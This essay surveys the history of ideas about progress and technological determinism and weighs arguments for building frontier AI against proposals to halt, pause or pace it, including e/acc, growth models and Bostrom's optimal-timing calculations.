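# The belief that AI progress cannot be stopped, and the fear of stopping it

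## The idea of progress and the claim that technology drives history

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these systems at a given time, and a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, compete to build it. Many people who build, fund or write about frontier AI believe the work must continue. They argue variously that progress in AI is good, that nobody can stop it, and that stopping it would be dangerous, perhaps more dangerous than the technology itself.

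People often combine the claims that AI progress is good, that it cannot be stopped, and that stopping it would be dangerous, but a person can hold any one of them and reject the other two. For example, an investor might expect AI to cure diseases, think governments could end its development next year if they wanted to, and be disappointed but not frightened if they did. A translator might think that AI is ruining her trade and that no law will stop it, but see no harm in a halt if one somehow came. A defence official might wish nobody had started and believe a treaty could end the work, but still fear a halt because a rival might cheat.

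In an essay for the magazine *Palladium*, Zimmerman (2026), a venture capitalist and co-founder of an AI company, called technology the most freeing force in human affairs. He granted that inventions build on one another in an order nobody chose, but insisted that people decide which technologies to develop and how far to take them.

If nobody can stop AI, a halt cannot hurt anyone, because there will never be one. Someone who claims both that AI is unstoppable and that stopping it would be a disaster must mean one of these claims more narrowly. They might mean, for example, that a single country can stop but the world cannot.

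### How progress came to mean technology

In *The Idea of Progress* (1920), the historian J. B. Bury described the idea as the belief that civilisation has moved, is moving and will go on moving in a desirable direction. He thought this belief was modern and that nobody could prove it. He also noted that it requires improvement to arise necessarily from human nature and society. If improvement depended on some outside will, it would not be guaranteed, and believers would be relying on divine providence again. The idea Bury described therefore closely linked the claim that progress is good with the claim that it cannot be stopped, long before anyone applied it to computers.

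The meaning of progress has changed, however. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, wrote a classic statement of the idea in 1793–94 while hiding from the revolutionary government. His *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* ends with a future stage in which inequality shrinks between and within nations, and human beings themselves improve. Condorcet expected science to help bring this about, but the goal was political and moral.

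The American cultural historian Leo Marx (2010) starts his history in *Technology* with that generation. In the seventeenth century, he writes, people used "progress" for step-by-step gains in a limited enterprise, such as making telescopes. By the time of the American and French revolutions, they applied it to the whole of history. Yet Condorcet, Franklin, Jefferson and similar thinkers celebrated machines only as a means, and judged progress by how far people had freed themselves from kings, aristocrats and churches. Franklin turned down a patent on his stove because he believed that people who enjoy the inventions of others should be glad to offer their own.

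In 1847 Senator Daniel Webster dedicated a stretch of railway in New Hampshire with a speech that treated the railway and the telegraph as progress in themselves, no longer as means to a political goal. Leo Marx attributes this change partly to complacency, because the republican revolutions seemed to have succeeded, and partly to money, because Webster's most influential constituents were factory owners, merchants and financiers. The merchants who founded the Lowell textile mills worried about inhumane working conditions, but they trusted machinery to bring prosperity to everyone in the long run and gave to charity in the meantime. Thoreau criticized such inventions as "improved means to an unimproved end".

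Rosalind Williams, a contributor to *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), which Smith edited with Leo Marx, dates the shift earlier. According to L. M. Sacasas's *“Does Technology Drive History?”: A Brief Review*, she finds that Condorcet and his older contemporary Turgot already believed that civilisation advances in step with science and technology. The two readings are compatible, because Condorcet could expect science to bring political progress and still care mainly about the politics. By Webster's day, people still expected civilisation to advance with science, but most no longer had the political goal.

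Faith in technology is older than the modern sense of the word. In English, "technology" first meant the study of the practical arts, and few people used it. Marx finds that the modern sense, machinery and technique taken together, caught on among American academics only around 1900 and reached the general public in the 1930s. He thinks people needed a new word because "machine" no longer fitted. A railway includes locomotives, track, signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, trained engineers and firemen, standard gauges and standard time zones. "Technology" was vague enough to cover all of that. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, traced the same change in Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition has "industrial science", while the 1961 edition covers every means by which a people supplies itself with material goods.

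Marx considers this vagueness hazardous. Once a word covers machines, firms, engineers and investors, speakers start to make it the subject of active verbs. His example is the common claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. This claim leaves out the people who bought the machines and dismissed the workers. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he writes. He thinks that talking as if it did relieves citizens of hard decisions and makes them feel more powerless.

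People often talk about AI as if technology were an outside force acting on society. Schneider, in *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”*, noticed students treating technology as a godlike force, and now recommends avoiding the word "technology" wherever possible. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses the example of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, who warned in an October 2025 video that AI could wipe out the working class. Sanders is critical of the companies that build AI, but in the video he still treated AI as an outside force acting on people. The remedies he offered, such as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, would help society adjust to AI without changing how AI develops.

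Marx's argument is limited because correcting the language people use about a railway does not change the railway. Sacasas points out that, by Marx's own account, something real existed before anyone had a word for it. It might constrain people whatever they call it.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. These are two separate ideas. Someone may be sure that AI will change how everyone works, for example, without thinking that its arrival was inevitable. The inevitability claim, that somebody will build advanced AI whatever any person, company or government decides, depends on the first idea.

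The economist Robert Heilbroner took the two ideas in turn in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill goes with feudal lords and the steam-mill with industrial capitalists, and asked whether inventions have to come in a fixed order. He thought they do, because different people often make the same discovery at about the same time and inventions rarely leap ahead. Nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to get power out of atoms. He also believed that many scientists would be willing to forecast in general terms what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He attributed this order to the limits of what people know and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. Watt and Boulton knew far more but still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, and steam power had to wait for a metalworking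 industry.

Heilbroner acknowledged that this fell short of proof and that he knew of no empirical studies. Even if technologies must come in a fixed order, so that nobody gets nuclear power before electricity, a society with electricity need not go on to nuclear power. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop such technology. Similarly, an argument that today's AI methods lead naturally to stronger ones only concerns what comes next if people keep developing AI.

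Heilbroner concluded that machines determine some features of a society but not others. Steam-powered factories needed managers, and semiskilled or unskilled workers who came to one place and kept the machinery's hours. They did not need capitalists, since the Soviet Union ran on much the same technical base. Society also shaped technology. Interchangeable parts were first tried in France and then in England, but didn't catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America largely because the government backed them. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. He guessed that the computer would bring a society of technicians and bureaucrats under either capitalism or communism.

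His conclusion is the part that bears most on AI. Technical change looks like an outside force, he argued, in one particular period of history, when markets and science have set it going and the institutions that could steer it are still rudimentary. If so, determinism is more or less true depending on how much public control exists, and people can change how much exists. (They would need far more, Heilbroner thought, than anything available in 1967.)

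The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in the same 1994 collection as Williams, complained that writers use "determinism" for three different things. On a norm-based account, technology seems to run by itself because people have come to judge everything by efficiency and output, and have stopped asking moral or political questions about it. On a nomological account, technology produces its social effects in a lawlike way, whatever people want. On an unintended-consequences account, the claim is only that nobody can foresee or fully control what an invention will do. Bimber held that only the nomological account should be called determinism, and that a theory of history strict enough to qualify would be implausible. Sacasas gives Heilbroner's essay as the representative example of the nomological account, which seems harsh, given how many qualifications Heilbroner made.

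The reason companies race affects what anyone could do about AI. If history has laws, no decision will matter, but if companies race because they judge everything by who is ahead, a different standard of judgement could end the race.

Winner used a broader term. "Autonomous technology", in his book, covers every version of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. The problem first struck him in December 1964 at Berkeley, where a student speaker urged a crowd to throw their bodies on the gears of "the machine" and make it stop. Winner did not suppose that machines have wills. He was concerned with large technical systems that people cannot easily do without, and with a reversal in which people trim their aims to suit the means they already have, as if a space agency went looking for missions to keep its rockets busy. (Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, older critics of technological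 society, had related worries.)

People who warn about AI can be determinists too, as well as enthusiasts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separates a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and determines social change, from a weaker one, in which technology and society influence each other but technology has more influence. Jedlička finds determinism in recent warnings about AI, particularly scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over the work. These scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and hardly anyone in them fights back. The complaint is fair, but a defender could reply that those who hold back lose out to competitors, which is roughly how the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains why determinism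 sometimes holds.

A false belief in determinism can still have effects, because people act on it. Williams even concluded that people, not machines, create technological determinism.

### Momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that both sides were right, at different times. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compares Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single consolidated system with several large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might make toast, light an office and read in bed on different kinds of electricity. Hughes attributed the difference to Parliament, not to British science or engineering. Its laws since 1882 had kept electricity companies within old parish and county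 boundaries so that local governments could go on regulating them.

Here politics plainly shaped the technology. Hughes argues that people can push a young system in many directions, but that it becomes harder to redirect as it grows, and begins to look the way determinists say all technology looks. He calls this "technological momentum". *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes his list of what adds to the momentum, which includes businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools. These have money, careers and training at stake in the existing system. *Momentum*, a short explanation of the concept, adds that large companies buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Some systems also grow for purely technical reasons. An electricity network, for example, runs more efficiently when it serves a wide area where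 demand varies through the day.

Large systems still change. American electric utilities are close to a textbook case of a mature system, but Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* describes a massive transformation of the industry within three decades.

AI has features of both ends of Hughes's scale. Its methods are young and keep changing, but Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" (Joe Biden's phrase) around it of giant companies, banks, venture capital, research organisations and government agencies, which looks a lot like Hughes's list. If Hughes was right, the longer people wait to change the course of AI, the harder it will be.

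### Halt, pause and pacing

Changing course can mean a halt, a pause or pacing. A *halt* ends the development of more capable AI, with no date for resuming it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. A *pause* is meant to end after a set time or once set conditions are met. In the same month, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Pacing* means slowing AI progress without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Several proposals from 2026 take this form, such as a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

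All three concern *more capable* AI, and none by definition requires anyone to switch off systems already in use. An objection to one may not apply to another. For example, the fear that a rival will pull ahead is a strong objection to an open-ended halt by one country, but a much weaker one to a two-month delay.

The main positions on AI combine these ideas in different ways. Some people start from the belief that progress is good and conclude that building AI is a duty and delay does harm. Others claim fewer benefits for AI but argue that stopping would be more dangerous than continuing. A third group considers the debate pointless because competition would defeat any attempt to stop. Supporters of pacing accept part of each argument but still want to slow down. Critics in the tradition of Leo Marx and Winner reject all claims of inevitability. They regard such claims as ideology and ask,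 as Williams did, whose interests they serve.

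## The case that building AI is a duty

Some supporters of AI think that building it is a moral obligation, beyond being useful, and that slowing it down is therefore wrong. They argue, roughly, that people live longer and better than their ancestors did because they know more. Intelligence produces knowledge, and AI adds to the supply of intelligence, perhaps enormously. On this view, holding AI back harms people by depriving them of cures, wealth and safety they would otherwise have had.

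Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the best-known statement of the argument that building AI is a duty. Andreessen co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Other writers reach much the same conclusion from physics, history or the philosophy of science, though they disagree about why progress matters and who it is for.

### Knowledge as life support

Much of the philosophy behind this case comes from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford. Deutsch rejects the common picture of the Earth as a spaceship whose life-support system nature provides. He points out that a winter night in Oxfordshire could kill an unprotected human within hours. People survive there because others worked out how to make clothes, houses, farms, hospitals, a power grid and sewers. On this view, a cautious society has no safe natural state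 to return to, and new problems keep arriving that only new knowledge can solve. A 2026 essay on the website Human Progress bases its defence of AI on Deutsch's ideas, and adds that life expectancy in 1900 was around half what it is today.

Andreessen reaches the same conclusion through economics. He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited.

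I find little to quarrel with in any of this as history.

The argument is harder to apply to one particular piece of knowledge than to knowledge in general. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (helpful), and the rest grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball, which nobody has drawn yet, would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A long run of white balls does not prove that the urn holds no black one, partly because nobody would be left to record drawing it.

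Defenders of AI still often argue from the good record of past technologies. According to a 2023 commentary in Advisor Perspectives, it would have been a mistake to stop or even slow the printing press or electricity. That is surely right, but neither could make plans, which is the ability that worries people about AI. The record of past technologies is therefore weak evidence about AI.

Deutsch's better answer is that every white ball removes some of the black ones. An asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and humans have recently begun to develop defences against asteroids. But if some inventions protect people against others, the order in which they arrive matters a great deal, which is a reason to choose it carefully. Natural catastrophes of this kind are also rare. That asteroid struck 66 million years ago. A civilisation that permanently stopped gaining knowledge would eventually face another,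 but one that delayed a single technology by five years would run almost no extra risk. Deutsch's argument is therefore a strong objection to permanently halting the growth of knowledge, but a very weak one to pausing AI.

### Intelligence, human and artificial

Andreessen calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and AI a universal problem solver. The Human Progress essay turns this into a challenge: anyone who is pessimistic about artificial intelligence should be pessimistic about intelligence in general. Its author compares Yudkowsky with H. P. Lovecraft, the horror writer whose characters uncover truths that they wish had stayed buried. (AI researchers have a running joke in which a language model is a Shoggoth, one of Lovecraft's monsters, wearing a smiley-face mask.)

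The comparison does not address Yudkowsky's fear. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI system will not care about people unless its makers build that in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Intelligence mainly helps whoever has it, and it can be used to harm others. The essay argues that if there are moral truths, any general intelligence should be able to discover them, whether it runs on brain cells or silicon. Perhaps so, but an AI could understand moral truths without acting on them, just as con artists often understand their victims' feelings very well and cheat them anyway. Deutsch holds that AIs are dangerous in the way humans are, and no more. That would be reassuring if AIs stayed roughly as capable as humans, but the case for a duty to build them depends on their becoming much more capable.

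How much more depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Researchers summarise its prospects with *r*, roughly the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about 18 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The gains from automation had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, but newer systems were probably getting close.

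### From benefit to obligation

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them.

Andreessen's accusation of murder is against people who stop others from building AI. It has some force, since a government that bans a medicine that works bears some responsibility for the patients who die without it. But someone who only declines to build a life-saving machine has not murdered anybody, or every programmer who makes video games would be guilty. So the argument supports a duty not to obstruct AI much better than a duty to build it. Even the duty not to obstruct has limits, because regulators hold back untested drugs that might kill people. Whether they are right depends on how many deaths the delay causes and how many it prevents, and Andreessen counts the people AI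 might save but not the people it might kill.

He also says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* argues instead that if progress is a fundamental moral good, then some people must be a fundamental moral evil, among them those who silenced Galileo and those who campaigned against nuclear power. This doesn't follow, because people can obstruct something good by mistake or to protect something else that is good. One reader objected that the "dangerous fringe" in favour of slowing AI includes some of the field's pioneers.

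The same essay argues against the inevitability claim. It criticizes researchers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any task a human can do on a computer) to arrive by itself for giving up fundamental research and rushing to make money. The investor Peter Thiel calls this attitude "indefinite optimism". A duty to build AI makes most sense to someone who thinks AI might not get built.

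Even if AI produces all the wealth its supporters expect, the people who need it may not get much of it. Andreessen answers with an estimate from the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions and the other 98% goes to society. But the estimate doesn't show how that 98% is divided among people. Andreessen also argues that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good the machines become. Comparative advantage does mean that people will still have something worth trading, but it doesn't guarantee that the trade will pay enough to live on if a machine can do the same job for pennies.

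Fortune (2026) reports the worry that AGI would make labour optional, so workers would not eventually benefit as they did from the Industrial Revolution. People would then need an income other than wages. Andreessen accepts social welfare programmes but rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". These concerns don't make a cure for cancer less valuable to the patients who receive it, but they do mean that a duty to people in general requires more than inventing things.

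### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, starts from physics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. The podcast Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starting from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself to absorb energy from its surroundings. They infer from this work that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. Life does this better than rocks, and intelligent life does it better still. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that does it on the scale of a civilisation. The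 movement aims to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

The physics behind the argument is weaker than it looks. One of the results it relies on, the Crooks fluctuation theorem, compares the probability of a process with that of the same process in reverse. The ratio is *e*^σ, where σ is the entropy produced, in suitable units, so a process that produces a lot of entropy is very unlikely to run backwards. But it doesn't follow that a future with more entropy is more likely than a different one with less. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast anything happens, so coal can lie in the ground for millions of years even though burning it would increase entropy.

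Even if the physics were right, a description of where the universe is heading would not show that anyone ought to help it along. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Some defenders of e/acc answer that nobody can win a fight against the universe. This replaces the claim that acceleration is good with the claim that resistance is futile, and if resistance is futile, acceleration will happen without a movement to promote it.

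Jezos and bayeslord also make an argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, under which average fitness in a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that central planners tend to suppress variety and understand too little about a complex society to steer it, so markets free to experiment will do better in the long run. This is a reasonable case against a regulator choosing one approved design for AI. But selection works by letting the worst variants fail while others survive, so it can improve a market of a thousand competing companies but can't help humanity if one experiment kills everyone.

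The movement also differs from Andreessen over who should benefit. He lists Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but insists that the machines work for us. The *Notes* profess no particular loyalty to biological life and predict that intelligence will spread to the stars in some other form. The goal of spreading intelligence gives no reason to think that AI will be good for people.

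### A society that stops exploring

Much of the case for AI is about character as well as welfare. Andreessen writes that societies, like sharks, grow or die. Without growth, he thinks, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people turn on each other and society decays. He describes the alternative as Nietzsche's "Last Man", who is comfortable and cautious, has discovered happiness, and no longer wants anything difficult. Lonsdale, another technology investor, presents e/acc as a remedy for a culture that has lost its nerve. He argues that societies work towards the stories they tell, and that people soured on technology as science fiction turned dystopian.

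The economist Tyler Cowen made a subtler version of the argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He writes that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no radical technological change, and that AI will end this. He compares AI to the printing press, which contributed to religious wars as well as to science. Nobody foresaw those effects, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI because every detailed forecast is improbable, including the one in which it kills everyone. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that works out, so people who argue about AI for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.

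One objection to building AI is that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. Cowen replies that nobody can stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway, so people might as well get something for their trouble. He also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and whether one with so little confidence would survive even without AI.

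Cowen's agnosticism is hard to maintain consistently. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is itself a forecast. And even when people can't foresee what a technology will do to society over a century, they can sometimes foresee what a faulty design will do next year, as engineers can with a nuclear reactor. His point about the end of stability is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep the world as it was in 1995, but it doesn't settle how fast the world should change.

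The worry about decay has some merit, since a country with no growth has to take from some people to give more to others. But this is an argument for growth as a whole, and a society could put off more capable AI and still explore space, build reactors and look for vaccines. A pause in AI looks like the end of exploration only to someone who treats AI as standing for all technology, as Andreessen does. He groups "existential risk" with sustainability and tech ethics in a single campaign "against technology and against life". 404 Media called this a strawman, since most people like technology in the abstract and object to particular things. This is a fair criticism of the manifesto, but some opponents of a pause have an economic argument for treating AI as a special case.

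### Pausing electricity in 1880

Supporters of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth, with AI as the one exception. Their opponents reply that stopping AI would be close to stopping technology itself. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour raises economic growth by a factor of ten or more, and most new inventions and gains in living standards would then come from AI. Opponents compare pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most of the others were about to depend on it.

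These models assume that growth comes from research and that discoveries get harder to make. In a common version, the stock of ideas *A* grows by *L*^λ*A*^φ a year, where *L* is the number of researchers, λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and φ is less than 1. In the long run, ideas grow at a rate of λ*n*/(1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers stops growing, *n* is zero and growth fades away. Human researchers take decades to raise and train. If AI could do their work, the economy could turn its extra output into more AI researchers, which would find more ideas and raise output again.

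In the models in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that feedback requires improvements in both *capability*, which determines what AI researchers can do, and *efficiency*, which determines how many of them the available computers can run. Without better efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number cannot keep growth exponential in these models. If only efficiency improves, growth is limited by the work that only humans can do.

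Economists disagree about how much such limits matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the dispute. Aghion and colleagues (2017) found that AI could in principle send growth towards infinity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold it back. Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach a similar result when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which means that plenty of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, if a new drug takes two years in the laboratory and eight in trials, patients would still wait eight years even if an AI finished the laboratory work in an afternoon. Davidson and colleagues (2026), however, find that growth could explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

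AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. In August 2026, some of the people who disagree bet on whether real US output per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (Marginal Revolution, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The rise is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will happen, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the first group need only think the chance is better than one in five. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, notes that those betting on fast growth are mostly AI researchers and those betting against it are mostly economists, and that even AI experts'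 most optimistic forecast was 5.3%.

The electricity analogy therefore depends on a contested prediction, and it has other problems even if the prediction is right. A pause would apply to more capable AI, while companies kept fitting existing systems into factories, hospitals and offices. Opponents of a pause can fairly answer that many proposals would restrict the supply of chips, which are also needed to train robots. Electricity also took decades to change the economy, and Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, expects AI to take decades too. If businesses need years to absorb what already exists, a short delay in developing more capable AI does less harm.

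More seriously, the growth argument undermines the comparison with electricity that it is meant to support. AI would drive nearly all growth only if it could replace people in research and most other work, which electricity never did. The more AI resembles the technology in the growth models, the less we can learn about its dangers from electricity in 1880.

Some who make the analogy accept this and deny that the danger is new. They point out that farming destroyed the world of hunter-gatherers, and whole cultures died through war and displacement, yet the larger human world went on. They say the world could likewise outlast the human species if digital minds inherited it. But the later growth of cities would have been little consolation to hunter-gatherers whose children were killed. The position is consistent, but it gives up the original reason for a duty to build AI, which was that withholding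 it harms people.

### Accelerationists and the calls for a slowdown

In 2026, before the calls for a slowdown that began in July, Andreessen was still arguing for speed, though on somewhat different grounds. In April, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that both utopians and doomers expect change too quickly, given the messy reality of eight billion people. In June, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy and infrastructure for many of the biggest barriers to progress.

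This is hard to reconcile with the manifesto. If slow institutions are what keep AI from saving lives, then delaying the next model by a few months would cause fewer deaths than he suggested in 2023, although he would no doubt count a mandatory delay as another barrier.

By September, opposition to a slowdown had become a mixed coalition, in which Smith counts five groups: libertarians and techno-optimists, who object on principle; a Trump administration worried about growth; investors worried about returns; people who fear that China would take the lead; and progressives who do not believe AI is as powerful as its makers say. Only the techno-optimists' objection depends on the idea that building AI is a duty.

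Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he hears from them is mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They agree with the enthusiasts that AI will be immensely powerful, but add that it might kill everyone. Since a shareholder can't profit from predicting that, Cowen's challenge can't distinguish the two groups.

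At least one writer has tried to combine acceleration with restraint. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Accelerationists have their own reason to consider this idea, since a serious AI accident could frighten the public far more than any essay about existential risk. That fear could hold AI back, as it did nuclear power, their favourite example of a technology held back by fear.

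## The case that stopping would be the greater danger

Someone can doubt that anybody has a duty to build AI and still fear a halt more than the technology. The four main reasons people give are that patients will die waiting for cures, an economy without AI may return to stagnation, a temporary stop may become permanent, and the authority that enforces it may become a tyranny. The concern about deaths applies even to a short pause, but a six-month pause is unlikely to lead to a world dictatorship.

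### What a year's delay costs

Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they keep up to date with United Nations figures, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, out of a world population of around 8.2 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs 63 million lives, while an AI that kills everyone costs 8.2 billion. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.77%, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.77 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who die during the delay would otherwise have lived only until the AI killed them.)

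How demanding that requirement is depends on how dangerous AI is. A year of safety work has to remove about a fourteenth of the risk if the risk is 10%, but about three quarters of it if the risk is 1%. People who accept the calculation can therefore still disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently.

The assumption that AI would end all deaths is also extreme, since it would have to stop car crashes and wars as well as cancer. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6.3 million more deaths, and the delay would break even if it cut the risk by 0.077 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300. Counting deaths also treats a 90-year-old's death as equal to a child's. If AI cured diseases without reversing ageing, many of the people it saved would gain only a few years, so counting years of life instead would lower the break-even point further.

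The cut in risk needed to justify a delay is even smaller if future people count. About 132 million babies were born in 2025. At that rate, 132 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, none of whom will exist if AI kills everyone first. If their lives count as much as ours, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts that risk by 0.045 percentage points, even if AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived.

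Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* applied this reasoning to the whole reachable universe. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives there, so each year of delay forgoes an enormous number of them. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, because a delay loses a few years out of billions, while extinction loses all of them. By his estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

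### Bostrom's case for hurrying

More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered when to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if only people now alive count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease eventually will. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building AI and playing Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette stays safe.

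His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases the average number of years people can expect to live when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%.

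Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In this model, the risk starts at *p* and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety work advances. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the most years of life on average is

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

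or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly, waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work saves more people than die during that year. The table shows some of the results.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
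| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions in risk are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

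The death rate in this model, 2.5% a year, exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose the rate to give the right average lifespan, but real deaths cluster in old age and most people alive today are fairly young. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using the real rate of 0.77% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is a little shorter, because today's population would age during the wait, but it is still around a decade.

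Other assumptions matter as much. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's best wait is zero, but it rises to 29 years when he discounts future years by 3% a year. It returns to zero when he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. People's interests differ too, since an 80-year-old has much less time to wait than a child. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

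In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have a finished AGI to test, then slows again as they run out of easy problems, so the best plan is often to hurry until AGI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a developer can pause at that point only if its rivals are far enough behind or will pause too, and Bostrom estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead. A race to reach AGI sooner could easily use up the time the plan sets aside for safety.

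Bostrom also accepts that better medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without AGI, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. The case for hurrying therefore rests largely on the harm ageing does, which research on ageing could also reduce.

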